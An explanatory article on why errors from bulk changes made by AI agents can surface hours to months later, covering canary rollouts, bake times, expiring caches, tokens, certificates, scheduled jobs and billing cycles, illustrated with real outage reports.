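# Delayed failures after bulk changes by AI agents, and how long to watch a canary before continuing

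## Canaries, bake time and why a passed check can mislead

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, which are programs for acting on other systems, such as by looking up a record, editing a setting or revoking a password. With the right tools, an agent can make a bulk change, which applies one operation to many items, in minutes. If the operation is wrong, the agent repeats the error thousands of times. Some of the damage appears immediately, but some appears hours, weeks or a year later, when a stored copy of some data expires, an invoice goes out or a deletion falls due. By then, the agent has long since reported that the job is done. A delayed failure is an error that becomes visible only after the change has been made and the immediate checks have passed.

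The usual safeguard is to try the change on a small part first, called the canary, and watch it for a set period, called the bake time or soak time, before changing the rest. The practice predates AI agents and grew up around software releases. Most of the well-documented delayed failures also come from people and conventional automation rather than agents. Deciding how long to watch is difficult, because a clean result after a short watch may be only weak evidence that the change is safe.

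### How an agent makes a bulk change

An agent making a bulk change often doesn't look at the accounts one by one, so it can miss a problem that a clerk correcting them by hand might notice partway through. *Programmatic tool calling*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes how the model writes a short Python program that calls a tool in a loop. The program runs in an isolated container, and the model sees only the final output, not the results of individual calls. For a job over N items, this reduces the number of trips through the model from N to one.

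Anthropic's examples are look-ups, such as checking 20 employees' expenses against their limits, where the method shrinks hundreds of kilobytes of data to a few lines. A similar loop could also edit records. The model would then use its judgement only once, when it writes the rule. Neither a person nor the model looks at one account before the program moves on to the next, unless a developer has built in a stop. The developer's own software answers each call, so a stop could naturally go there. At the end, the model may read a line such as "20,000 updated, 0 errors", which can be accurate about the edits going through even if the rule behind them was wrong.

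### A staged rollout, step by step

Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as deploying a change partially and for a limited time, and evaluating it. The part that receives the change is the canary, and the rest is the control. The name comes from the birds that miners took underground, which gas overcame before it overcame people because the birds are smaller and breathe faster.

A rollout begins by applying the change to the canary alone. *Amazon ECS canary deployments*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes sending 10% of the traffic to the new version and keeping 90% on the old one. Quick checks then test whether the new version responds and the edits went through. After that the canary bakes, meaning it runs under observation before the rollout continues. Clare Liguori, an engineer at AWS, explains that some harm is "slow burning" and does not show during the deployment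 itself, especially if few people are using the service at the time. Microsoft adds that office workers come online in the morning and gamers in the evening, so a change that has run through only one of those periods is only partly tested.

If the bake ends without an alarm, the next step is promotion, the decision to extend the change to the next stage. At AWS, the pipeline usually makes this decision automatically, then repeats the cycle on a larger share of the system. An alarm triggers a rollback, which returns the system to its state before the change, often before the on-call engineer has started work on the problem. The ECS documentation suggests a bake time of 10 to 30 minutes, while some stages of Amazon's internal pipelines take hours.

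Google gives the example of a bad release that makes 20% of the requests it handles fail. If it goes only to a canary with 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail, instead of the 20% that would fail in a full release. An overall failure rate of 1% can pass for ordinary noise, so the control matters. The problem is unmistakable when the canary's 20% failure rate is compared with almost no failures in the control.

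Canaries are clearly useful for catching faults that appear quickly. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a change to YouTube's caching settings that engineers were "pretty sure" was harmless. They pushed it everywhere at once, and it disrupted the service for 13 minutes. A canary would very likely have exposed the problem while most viewers were still on the old settings.

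It is less certain how well this applies to agents. In *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*, Brooker uses "deployment" for every change to a live system, including operators' actions in general, and an agent editing accounts is plainly acting as an operator. But there is little direct evidence. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that help to run networks and computer systems, found 13 working systems to compare. Eight could only read, and five could propose changes or make limited ones. No evaluation tested any of the 13 through the whole process of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback.

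*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a canary stage for agents that modify themselves, with an explicit condition for stopping and an explicit authority to stop. It also lists ways to keep the canary small that have no close counterpart in a traffic split, such as capping the number of tool calls and limiting which data the agent may touch. Both ideas also seem to suit bulk changes. An agent that writes one loop over 20,000 accounts has no canary unless something outside the loop limits it to the first few hundred.

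Rollback carries over least well from software releases to bulk edits of records. *Canary Release*, an article on the standard technique for software, describes rolling back as routing users to the old version, which is still there. An edited customer record has no old version unless somebody saved one. Brooker writes that in systems that store data, no amount of rolling back will repair data that is corrupt, lost or leaked. A fault that slips past the canary therefore tends to do more damage in a bulk edit than in a software release, which is a reason to care about what the bake time can catch.

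### Applied, active, noticed

A fault can sit in a system for a long time without having any effect. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the cause of an error, and an error as the part of the system's state that the fault has made wrong. A failure occurs when the service that users receive departs from what it should be. A fault is dormant until it produces an error, when it becomes active. An undetected error is latent.

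Three moments matter for a bulk change, and people easily run them together:

1. The agent applies the change.
2. The fault in it becomes active.
3. Someone, or some monitoring program, notices the failure.

The trigger is the event that turns the hidden fault into a visible failure, such as an expiry, a scheduled run or an unusual input. The detection delay is the time from the first moment to the third.

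Google's standard form for incident reviews also records the trigger separately from the root cause, but Google uses the word "trigger" more broadly. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of reviews from 2010 to 2017, lists new program versions (37%) and new configurations (31%) as the most common triggers, so it counts the change itself as the trigger. This usage fits cases where a change introduces a fault that takes effect immediately. It also fits cases where a harmless-looking change activates an older fault, which Microsoft considers a risk of every configuration change. It fits delayed failures poorly, because the change may have been pushed weeks before the failure.

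*Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) describes a failure that occurred days after the faulty setting was loaded. One installation of Squid, a widely used web proxy (a program that fetches pages on behalf of other computers), had a setting that pointed to a program file that did not exist. Squid read the setting at start-up without checking it, and did not use it until log rotation, when it closes the old log files and starts new ones. The proxy served requests normally for days. When log rotation began, the system hung for more than seven hours. Diagnosis took 48 hours and included two incorrect patches.

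In Squid's case most of the detection delay fell between the first moment and the second; once the proxy hung, people knew about it. It can also fall later. An invoice with the wrong tax rate is already a failure on the day it goes out, yet the customer may not query it for six weeks. Written out:

detection delay = (time active − time applied) + (time noticed − time active)

A bake time protects the rest of the system only if it is at least as long as the time the fault stays dormant plus the time it takes to notice the symptoms. With Squid, the canary would have passed a one-day bake, but a one-week bake might have caught the fault. Better monitoring shortens the time it takes to notice symptoms, sometimes to seconds, but it doesn't shorten the dormant period, because a dormant fault has no symptoms.

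Faults that take a long time to appear can be both common and severe. In Xu and colleagues' paper, 47.6% of the configuration problems that customers brought to one large American storage company were latent, meaning that they escaped the checks at start-up, but these made up 75% of the high-severity cases. The median latent problem also took about four times as long to diagnose as the median non-latent one, although the averages were much closer. The data come from one unnamed company and include only problems that customers reported, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of all changes will fail late.

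Brooker points out that waiting between stages rests on two assumptions that people seldom state: that problems become visible some time after the change, and that this time is short enough for the wait to catch a good share of them. The first seems safe to Brooker, but the second seems "less obvious", since a subtle problem may take longer to appear than anyone is willing to wait. The wait also tests the changed part only if someone uses it during the bake. Google's rule for batch systems similarly ties the length of a canary to the work done. The canary should last at least as long as it takes to process one unit of work, which might be an hour for a video encoder and is arguably a month for a billing system.

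### Two hundred accounts out of 20,000

In an invented example, a company asks an agent to tidy 20,000 customer accounts by removing credentials that look unused, correcting the billing fields, and shortening the time the company keeps each customer's data. The credentials are passwords and access keys, including those that customers' own programs use. The agent sensibly starts with 200 accounts chosen at random, at 10:00 on 2 March. By 10:10 every check has passed. The 200 customers can still sign in, the billing fields have the right format, the new retention period reads back correctly, and the error rate for the 200 is no higher than for the other 19,800.

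Each part of the job could still fail on a later date.

| Part of the change | Dates on which it could fail |
|---|---|
| Removing credentials | 2 March, 11:00 (a stored copy expires); 31 March (a quarterly report); the following January (a yearly export) |
| Correcting billing fields | 1 April (the invoice run); 1 May (a grace period ends) |
| Shortening retention | 3 March, 02:00 (a nightly deletion job); 2 April (the last day for restoring what it deleted); the following February (an audit) |

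None of these dates falls before 10:10 on 2 March. The checks were accurate and the agent read them correctly, but they gave almost no information about anything in the right-hand column.

A larger canary is more likely to include a rare fault, but it does not make a delayed fault appear sooner. Suppose the agent's rule is wrong for 20 of the 20,000 accounts. A random sample of 200 will include at least one of those 20 about 18% of the time, and a random sample of 2,000 will do so about 88% of the time. But at 10:10 the accounts in the larger canary have still been watched for only ten minutes each. That adds up to 333 hours of account-time, none of it on 1 April, so a fault that appears only on that date would go undetected.

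Google notes that the faster a service processes requests, the less time it needs to collect a representative sample, so a busy website can run a shorter canary if its requests are much alike whatever the date. Higher volume does not reveal a fault that depends on an event that has not yet happened to any account. New Relic, a maker of monitoring software, reports a 2018 conference talk in which the Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič treated canary time and canary size as separate concerns. A slower rollout gives better data but delays the change, while a larger canary represents the whole better but harms more users if the change is bad.

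A larger canary does help to the extent that the accounts run on different schedules. If the company spread its billing dates evenly over the month, six or seven of the 200 accounts would be invoiced each day, and a larger canary would probably produce the first bad invoice sooner. Here all the accounts are invoiced on 1 April, so a larger canary would only produce more bad invoices that morning.

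Promoting the change also removes the control group. At 10:10 the company still has 19,800 untouched accounts to compare with the 200. Once the agent has changed them all, the company can only compare April with March if complaints rise in April. Google warns against relying on such before-and-after comparisons because so much else changes with time. But to keep the control group until every date in the table has passed, the company would have to leave a job that takes minutes 1% finished until the following February, with every unused credential on the other 19,800 accounts still working.

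## Expiring caches, tokens and certificates

In the example of the 20,000 accounts, the first failure could come at 11:00, an hour after the agent removed the credentials, when a stored copy expires. Programs keep such copies in a cache to avoid fetching the same data repeatedly. Each copy has a time to live (TTL), which is how long a program may use it before fetching a fresh one.

A cache hides a bad change in four steps:

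1. The agent changes a record at the source.
2. Clients, meaning the programs that use the record, keep working from their old copies, so nothing fails.
3. A client's copy expires, and the client fetches the record again.
4. The client starts using the new data, and only now can the error do any harm.

A check run immediately after a change may pass only because a cache returned the old data. Querying the source directly avoids this, but it only confirms the edit and doesn't test how clients will handle it.

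### How much a short bake tests

Suppose that clients made their copies at evenly spread times, and that every copy lives for a time L. At the moment of the change, the time left on the copies is spread evenly between zero and L. After a time t, every copy that had less than t left has expired, so:

share of copies replaced = min(1, t/L)

If L is 24 hours, a one-hour bake tests about 4% of the copies, a six-hour bake tests 25%, and only a full day tests them all. In a canary of 200 accounts, a one-hour bake would test about eight accounts.

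The cache also makes failures harder to detect. If the new record breaks every client, 4% of clients will be failing after an hour, which decent monitoring should detect. If it breaks one client in 100, only 0.04% will be failing, and a canary of 200 will most likely contain no failures.

In practice, cached copies often don't expire at evenly spread times. If one copy serves every account, the share of accounts tested jumps from 0% to 100% when that copy expires. Office workers who all sign in at nine o'clock have copies that expire at about the same time, and a laptop that is switched off fetches nothing until its owner comes back. It is therefore safer to wait for the whole of L, or to lower the TTL well before the change.

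The Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as slack.com into numerical addresses, depends heavily on caches. Servers called resolvers look up names for users and keep the answers until they expire. Since everyone looks up the same record, it can be hard to give a new version to 5% of users and keep the rest on the old one. The new version still reaches users gradually as cached copies expire, but the operator doesn't control this rollout.

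An operator can't quickly reverse a bad change to a cached record. Suppose the TTL is 24 hours and the operator restores the old record after one hour. By then about 4% of clients have fetched the bad version, and each may stay broken for 24 hours after fetching it, unless the client retries early or somebody clears its cache.

Recovery is much faster when cached copies expire quickly. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how a defect in DNS automation emptied the record for DynamoDB, a database service, in October 2025. Engineers restored the DNS information by 2:25 a.m., and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as their cached records expired.

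A deletion can also cause a delayed failure if it takes time to spread through a system. On 21 March 2025, engineers at the internet company Cloudflare deleted old storage credentials at 20:37 UTC, wrongly believing that the live service had switched to the new ones. The service did not begin to degrade until 21:38, and then did so gradually. A 30-minute bake, the top of the range in Amazon's ECS documentation, would have ended without an alarm.

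### Login tokens and the keys that verify them

When someone signs in, the login service issues a token, a signed pass that programs can use for a limited time. If an agent wrongly disables an account, its owner may be able to keep working until the token expires. Microsoft gives its standard access tokens a random lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes, or 75 on average. If programs replace their tokens only when they expire, about 40% of programs will need a new token during a 30-minute bake, and about 80% during a one-hour bake.

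Some Microsoft tokens last 24 to 28 hours, but only where both the program and the service support near-immediate revocation after critical events, such as an administrator disabling the account. For a change that isn't a critical event, a 30-minute bake would test only about 2% of these tokens.

The login service signs each token with a private key and publishes a list of the matching public keys. Programs that receive tokens keep their own cached copy of this list and use it to check the signatures. Microsoft recommends refreshing that copy every 24 hours. It also recommends fetching the list immediately when a token fails the check, but no more than once every five minutes.

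When the login service adds a key, a program that fails to verify a token signed with it fetches the key list again and finds the new key. Removing a key is riskier. A program with an old list still accepts tokens signed with the removed key, so nothing prompts it to refresh. If the key was removed while valid tokens signed with it were still in use, those tokens start to fail as one program after another updates its list, and fetching the list again doesn't help.

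The OpenID Connect standard for logins, quoted in *Key rotation should require a delay*, accordingly recommends keeping recently retired keys on the list. Brennenstuhl (2025), in *JSON Web Keys (JWK)*, gives the rule that the online retailer Zalando uses to decide for how long:

earliest safe removal = time the key stopped signing + longest token lifetime + safety margin

If a key signs its last token at noon on Monday, tokens live for 24 hours and the margin is one hour, the key can be removed at 13:00 on Tuesday. Zalando also waits between publishing a new key and signing with it, so that clients have time to fetch the updated list of keys.

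On 15 March 2021, an automated system at Microsoft deleted a signing key too early, according to the company's preliminary analysis, as relayed in *Notification* (Turscak, 2021). The system regularly deleted keys that were no longer in use. Staff had marked this key "retain" for longer than usual to support a complicated migration between clouds, but a bug made the system ignore the mark. The published list of keys changed at about 19:00 UTC. As applications picked up the new list, they stopped accepting tokens signed with the deleted key, and people could not sign in to Teams, Office, Xbox Live and many other services.

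Microsoft restored the list at 21:05, but applications refreshed their copies at different speeds. Some storage services recovered only after engineers pushed an update that forced a refresh. Microsoft declared the incident over at 09:25 the next morning, 12 hours and 20 minutes after the rollback. The company had already built staged protections for adding a key, but those for removing one were not due until the middle of the year. No AI agent was involved, but an agent removing unused credentials could easily make the same mistake if its rule for identifying them left out an exception.

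### When cached records outlast a rollback

Slack, the workplace messaging company, had an outage on 30 September 2021 in which the rollback did more damage than the original fault. Its engineers were turning on DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS records so that resolvers can detect forged answers. Slack's *The Case of the Recursive Resolvers* explains that DNSSEC applies to a whole domain at once, so the engineers could not try it on part of slack.com.

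To use DNSSEC on a .com domain, the owner signs the domain's records and the .com registry publishes a matching DS record, which causes resolvers to start checking the signatures. Slack's engineers turned on signing, ran their checks and let the change soak for three hours. They then had the DS record published, and the checks passed again. Soon afterwards, users reported that Slack would not load. The soak could not have revealed much about this problem because it ended before resolvers started enforcing the signatures.

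The cause was a bug in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Many devices first request an IPv6 address, the newer type, which Slack did not publish for app.slack.com. Route 53's signed reply failed to indicate that an IPv4 address, the older type, was available. Some resolvers, including Google's, therefore treated the domain as having no address at all and cached that result. The bug affected only domains with a wildcard record, which covers any name under the domain. Slack's other critical domains had run DNSSEC for at least a month without trouble, but none had a wildcard record.

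The engineers first withdrew the DS record. After nearly an hour without improvement, they also turned off signing, and look-ups began to fail around the world. Resolvers that still had the DS record cached required signatures, found none, and rejected every answer for slack.com. The .com registry sets a TTL of 24 hours for DS records, which some resolvers shorten; Google's keeps them for six hours. The engineers had understood from expert advice that resolvers never cached DS records at the .com level. They had safely turned off signing after two earlier attempts that month, but they had not published the DS record in either attempt.

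The turnover formula overestimates how quickly cached copies expire in a case like this. The DS record was new, so many copies had most of their 24 hours left. Slack asked internet providers to clear their caches, which helped most people, but users of smaller resolvers had to wait for the copies to expire. The outage lasted 24 hours and affected less than 1% of Slack's online users. The Stack's *Slack outage* put their number in the tens of thousands.

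Zalando's rule for keys would also have helped here. After withdrawing the DS record, Slack could have kept signing until the last cached copy expired a day later. But people affected by the original bug might have had to wait longer for a fix, which is hard to accept during an outage. Turning signing back on wouldn't have worked, because Route 53 would have generated a different key.

Slack's engineers also missed the warning that Amazon's web console displays when somebody turns off signing, because they made their DNS changes through Terraform, a tool that applies settings from files. An AI agent usually works through similar interfaces, so it could miss the same kind of warning.

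### Certificates that stop renewing

A website's certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real owner of the domain. Browsers reject expired certificates, so most organisations run an automatic job that renews them some weeks before they expire. If an agent breaks that job, the site works normally until the existing certificate expires.

Certificate renewal is easy to break by accident. According to AWS's *Renewal for domains validated by DNS*, a certificate renews automatically only if a particular DNS record is still in place for every name on it. Ordinary visitors never use these records, so an agent clearing out unused records might well delete them. Deleting the record is also one of the two methods AWS gives for stopping renewal on purpose.

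Something very similar happened to Bazel (2026), Google's tool for building software. A single 90-day certificate covered several of the project's web addresses and had renewed without trouble for more than two years. On 30 October 2025, the team removed the DNS record for an address it no longer used. The renewal system needed to reach every address on the certificate, so renewal failed repeatedly from late November, without alerting anyone. The certificate expired on 26 December, 57 days after the change, and builds immediately began to fail for many users.

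The outage lasted about 13 hours, partly because much of the team was on holiday. A four-week wait would have ended at about the time of the first failed renewal, when every website was still working. The removed address was the only one that nobody needed, so checking it for problems would have been pointless.

If the job that renews a site's certificate breaks, the site fails between R and V days later, where V is the certificate's lifetime and R is the number of days left when renewal is due. For a 90-day certificate that renews with 30 days left, the delay ranges from 30 days, if the job breaks just before a renewal, to 90 days, if it breaks just after one. The average delay is 60 days if the break is equally likely to fall on any day of the cycle.

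The renewal itself fails earlier, between 0 and 60 days after the break in this example, so an alert on failed renewals gives 30 days' warning. Bazel had no such alert, although its team had made a note to set one up after a similar outage. *Incident*, a report by the team that runs the website of the programming language Haskell, describes the same problem. Renewals failed for a month and the errors were in the logs, but nobody saw them until the certificate expired.

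Which of these events you monitor during the bake matters a great deal. Suppose an agent breaks a renewal script that serves 1,000 certificates with evenly spread dates. No site fails for 30 days, after which about 17 fail each day. But about 17 renewals fail on the first day, so a one-day bake would catch the problem if someone were monitoring renewals. With a canary of only ten certificates, a one-day bake would probably miss it, because there is only about a 15% chance that even one is due for renewal that day.

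### What shorter lifetimes change

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47 in stages. No certificate issuer or browser maker voted against it, though five issuers abstained. The main reason for the cut is security, because an older certificate is more likely to contain details that are no longer true.

Helme, who writes about web security, lists the dates. The table's last two columns assume that a certificate is renewed two thirds of the way through its life. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, suggests this timing in *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*.

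| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Time from broken renewal job to expiry | Renewals per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 133 to 398 days | 1.4 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 67 to 200 days | 2.7 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 33 to 100 days | 5.5 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 16 to 47 days | 11.6 |

People will therefore notice a broken job sooner. At the old maximum, it could go unnoticed for over a year, and by then few people would connect the outage with the change. At 47 days, it will show up within seven weeks, which is still far longer than any bake time measured in hours.

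More renewals will also fail each year, because there will be more of them. If a company has 1,000 certificates and one renewal in 1,000 fails permanently, it can expect 1.4 failures a year with 398-day certificates and 11.6 with 47-day ones. The company will also have less time to repair each failure, because the time between the first failed attempt and expiry will fall from 133 days to 16.

The CA/Browser Forum expects shorter lifetimes to encourage better automation, which could make each renewal more reliable. That seems plausible, since a monthly job gets more attention than a yearly one. But the failure rate per renewal would have to fall more than eightfold to keep the number of failures per year from rising. Certificates also expire at organisations that renew them automatically, as happened at Bazel (Surfing Complexity, *The dangers of SSL certificates*, 2025).

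The ballot removes another source of delay. An issuer may currently skip checking that a customer controls a domain if it has done so recently, and the ballot cuts the maximum gap between checks from 398 days to 10. With a long gap, a renewal could succeed using an old check even after someone had deleted the DNS record behind it, and the failure would not appear until a later renewal. With a ten-day gap and 47-day certificates, a normal renewal will always need a new check.

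Even with a short lifetime, someone has to notice the expiry. A 2026 report in Mozilla's bug tracker describes a set of test websites whose 30-day certificates expired on 8 June. The operators' monitoring was set to ignore certificate errors, so they didn't find the problem until a monthly review on 1 July, 23 days later.

The shorter limits will break some renewal jobs. Let's Encrypt warns about jobs that renew every 60 days. These work with its current 90-day certificates and will still work, with four days to spare, when the default lifetime drops to 64 days on 10 February 2027. On 16 February 2028 the default drops to 45 days. A certificate issued that day will expire on 1 April, 15 days before a job on a 60-day timer replaces it.

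## Scheduled jobs, billing cycles and grace periods

Certificate renewal is one of many jobs that run on a timer. Others back up files every night, send a report every Monday, issue invoices each month or close the accounts each quarter. If an agent damages something a job needs, the job won't fail until it next runs. Someone who knows which jobs depend on what the agent changed can often look up the date of the failure in advance.

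### The chance that a job runs during the bake

Suppose a job runs every P hours and a bake of T hours starts at a random moment. The next run is equally likely to come at any time between zero and P hours later, so:

chance that the job runs during the bake = min(1, T/P)

| How often the job runs | 1-hour bake | 12-hour bake | 3-day bake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly | 4% | 50% | 100% |
| Weekly | 0.6% | 7% | 43% |
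| Monthly | 0.1% | 1.6% | 10% |
| Quarterly | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Yearly | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The formula looks like the one for expiring caches, but here it gives the chance that the job runs during the bake. If 24-hour cached copies expire at evenly spread times, a one-hour bake always tests a small share of them. A one-hour bake will miss a nightly job 23 times out of 24, and then it tests nothing. If the job does run during the bake, everything is tested.

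The chances in the table are slightly too high, because a run that starts during the bake may not finish in time. If the job takes D hours and people can judge only the finished result, the chance falls to (T − D)/P. For a nightly job that takes four hours, a 12-hour bake has a 33% chance of covering a full run, not 50%. If the change affects several jobs, the chance that all of them run during the bake is no higher than the chance for the least frequent one.

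People also rarely start a bake at a random time. In the example of the 20,000 accounts, the agent changed its canary at 10:00, and the nightly deletion job runs at 02:00. A 12-hour bake started at 10:00 would end at 22:00 and miss the job every time, while one started at 16:00 would always catch it. The 50% in the table is the average of these two cases.

The start date also determines how long a canary must wait for the monthly invoice run. A canary that starts on 2 March waits 30 days for the run on 1 April, almost the longest wait possible, while one that starts on 30 March waits two days. Moving the start does little harm if the change isn't urgent, whereas waiting a whole cycle is a long delay for a job that takes minutes. One drawback of starting at the end of the month is that finance staff are busiest then and may not have time to look at 200 invoices.

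### Credentials that look unused

Suppose that on 2 March the agent checks the last 30 days of logs, back to 31 January, to decide whether a credential is unused. A quarterly report last used the credential on 31 December, so the agent finds no sign of use and removes it. The report fails on 31 March, and if nobody is waiting for it, the company may not find out until later.

Thirty days is a realistic cutoff for removing unused accounts and credentials. Microsoft recommends removing application credentials unused for more than 30 days, because an attacker who obtained one could use it to reach other systems. CIS, the Center for Internet Security, sets a limit of 45 days for dormant accounts. Google Cloud's *Find unused service accounts* uses 90 days for service accounts, which programs use to sign in. *How to detect stale/orphaned service accounts*, a guide for Windows administrators, lists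 the 30-day purge as a common mistake, because accounts used only for monthly, quarterly or seasonal work can look unused.

The job formula also applies to logs of past runs. If a job runs every P days, a log that covers the last W days has a min(1, W/P) chance of including a run. For a quarterly job, that is about 33% with a 30-day log and 49% with a 45-day log. A 90-day log nearly always includes a run, but it can miss one because a quarter can last 92 days. On 30 December, a 90-day log starts on 1 October, the day after the previous quarterly run. An agent that used this log to find unused credentials would remove the job's credential one day before the next run on 31 December.

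Whether a 90-day log includes a yearly job also depends on luck. On 2 March, the log would include a yearly export that ran in January, but if the company did the same clean-up in June, the log would miss it.

A log and a bake can share the work. If a job runs every P days and the last W days contain no run, the next run must be less than P − W days away. A bake of T days is therefore certain to include it if:

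W + T ≥ P

If a job runs every 92 days, a 30-day log requires a 62-day bake, while a 90-day log requires only two days. Each extra day of log saves a day of waiting. According to AWS's *Identify unused IAM roles and remove them confidently* (2019), AWS keeps each IAM role's last-used date for 400 days, which is long enough to cover a yearly job without any bake.

People may not use all of the log they have. The same AWS article describes an imaginary administrator who deletes roles (sets of permissions) that nobody has used for 90 days. For a role last used two months ago, the administrator looks up what it was used for and may ask the team. This check helps protect a role that a quarterly job needs, but an agent working through a loop would skip it unless somebody wrote it into the rule.

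The calculation also assumes that the log records every kind of use, but some logs don't. Google Cloud warns that its records leave out requests made with certain API keys (passwords for programs) and sign-ins to some Google services outside its cloud. An account can therefore be used every day and still appear unused, and a longer log won't reveal the mistake. Google Cloud recommends checking a second set of usage figures before disabling or deleting anything.

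Another solution is to make rare jobs show activity more often. Microsoft flags whole applications as unused after 90 days, a limit that customers can't change, and suggests that they use any application they still need more often than that. Similarly, a quarterly job could sign in every two weeks just to show that its credential is still in use.

### One date for everyone, or one for each customer

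Month-end closing, when a company finalises its accounts for the month, happens on the same date for everything it covers. Subscription invoices are often spread over the month because customers join at different times. According to *Billing cycles*, a payments company's documentation, a subscription renews by default on the anniversary of the customer's first successful payment, so someone who first paid on the 9th pays on the 9th of every month.

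Suppose the agent's rule for correcting billing fields is wrong for 5% of accounts, or about ten of the 200 in the canary and 1,000 of the full 20,000. When the errors show up depends on how the company bills.

| | All invoices on 1 April | Invoices spread evenly over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Canary invoices on the first day | 0 | about 7 |
| Chance of a wrong invoice on the first day | 0% | 29% |
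| Chance of a wrong invoice in the first week | 0% | 91% |
| Wrong invoices after promotion | 1,000 in one day | about 33 a day |

The percentages come from 1 − 0.95^n, where n is the number of canary invoices so far.

If all accounts are billed on the same date, the evidence arrives late but is hard to miss. If billing dates are spread out, it starts to arrive on the first day, but 33 wrong invoices among nearly 670 may not stand out from the usual billing complaints. If the rule were wrong for only 20 of the 20,000 accounts, it would produce less than one wrong invoice a day on average.

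Spreading out billing dates also limits the damage if the company reacts quickly. If it finds the fault three days after changing all the accounts, about 100 customers will have received a wrong invoice, compared with about 470 after two weeks.

A bake tests renewal invoices only for the canary accounts that renew during it, so it is worth counting those accounts beforehand. If the 200 customers pay yearly, only about four of them renew in a week, and the chance of seeing a wrong invoice in that week drops from 91% to 18%. Renewals can also fall on the same day. Customers whom the company imported from another system on one day may all share an anniversary, and *Billing cycles* describes a setting that pins renewals to a particular day.

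The company could instead choose 200 accounts that renew tomorrow, which would produce all 200 invoices in a day. The sample would be less random, but probably not by much, since the day of the month someone joined usually has little to do with what they buy.

### From a wrong field to a complaint

Suppose the company bills through Stripe, a payments firm, and the agent enters a wrong price for some customers on 2 March. Stripe's *Subscription invoices* sets out what happens at renewal:

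1. On 1 April, Stripe creates the invoice and leaves it as a draft for about an hour.
2. Stripe finalises the invoice, after which the company normally can't change the amount.
3. Stripe tries to charge the customer's usual payment method.

The customer notices the error some time after that, perhaps when an accountant goes through the month's payments.

The hour an invoice spends as a draft is the last good chance to stop the error. Stripe notifies the company's software about each new invoice, and the company can pause collection while somebody reviews it. Because that hour may fall in the middle of the night, a program could compare each draft with the customer's previous invoice and hold any that differ by more than, say, 20%. If the company's software fails to acknowledge the notification, Stripe waits up to 72 hours before finalising invoices with automatic collection, according to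 Stripe's *Using webhooks with subscriptions*.

The company could also have found this error on 2 March. Stripe can preview a customer's next invoice, including the base price, discounts and any credit. A program could generate two hundred previews in minutes, and comparing them with the February invoices would probably reveal a wrong price 30 days early. Simulated billing clocks test more than previews do, by running a test customer through a month in a short time. Issuing a real one-off invoice is a less reliable test, because Stripe doesn't apply a subscription's tax rates to manually created invoices and a wrong tax rate would be missed.

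Corrections can arrive late too. If the company adds a correcting item during the draft hour without specifying the invoice, Stripe puts the item on the next one. The customer then gets a wrong bill in April and the correction in May. Stripe also copies the subscription's metadata, such as a customer's department code, to each invoice when it creates the invoice, so correcting the subscription afterwards doesn't change that copy.

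If an overcharged customer takes six weeks to query the April invoice, the complaint arrives on 13 May, 72 days after the edit. By then the May invoice has repeated the error. An error that lowers bills is harder to catch and could last until an audit, because customers who pay too little mostly don't complain.

Checking the running totals before the invoice goes out often fails to catch errors in usage-based charges in time, because cost data arrives late. For larger customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, it typically takes 8 to 24 hours to appear, according to Microsoft's documentation. If an agent changes a setting that doubles the cost of the canary's servers, a 12-hour bake may end before any of the extra cost is visible.

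The figures are also only estimates until Microsoft issues the invoice, and they leave out taxes and credits, so they won't show an error in either. Some differences between the estimate and the invoice are harmless. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer uses a service in December at $86 a unit, and the price rises to $100 on 1 January. The estimate shows the December usage at $100 but the invoice uses $86, so a program that compared the two would raise a false alarm.

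Azure usually closes a billing period within three days of its end, but charges can change until the fifth day. A March bake would therefore have to continue until about 5 April to test a change to usage billing properly.

Some billing errors go unnoticed until an invoice has gone out and its grace period has ended. Suppose the agent replaces a customer's billing email address with an old one on 2 March. On 1 April, the invoice goes to an inbox that nobody reads. Nobody pays it, so the company suspends the account when the 30-day grace period ends on 1 May. The customer first learns of the problem when the service stops, 60 days after the edit.

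### Google's outage of 14 December 2020

A grace period delays the enforcement of a rule, usually to give people time to comply or object. If the rule acts on bad data, the grace period also delays the failure. This happened to Google in 2020, though through ordinary automation rather than an AI agent.

Google's User ID Service keeps a unique identifier for every Google account and handles the tokens and cookies that keep people signed in. Automated software sets a quota that limits the resources the service can use. In October 2020, Google registered the service with a new quota system but left parts of the old one in place. Those parts wrongly reported the service's usage as zero.

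SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* quotes Google's incident report as saying that a grace period initially kept the quota from changing. When the grace period expired, the software cut the quota to match the supposed lack of use. Google had safety checks to prevent unintended quota changes, but none covered a single service with a reported load of zero.

The account database has several copies, one of which, the leader, coordinates updates. SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020) quotes Google's explanation that the smaller quota stopped the leader from writing. Most of the data the service read was soon out of date. The service rejects outdated data for security reasons, so it could no longer verify users' identities.

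The times below are in UTC. Most come from GitLab's *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020), which combines Google's timeline with GitLab's own. The start time of the sign-in failure comes from Google's statement, as quoted by The Interface (2020).

- **11:43:** The quota falls, and the database leader can no longer write.
- **11:46:** Sign-in checks begin to fail for all Google accounts.
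- **12:08:** Engineers identify the cause and a possible fix.
- **12:22:** They turn off quota enforcement in one data centre.
- **12:27:** They turn it off in all the others.
- **12:33:** Error rates return to normal, 47 minutes after the failures began.

Even during a worldwide outage, the engineers tried their fix on a canary for five minutes.

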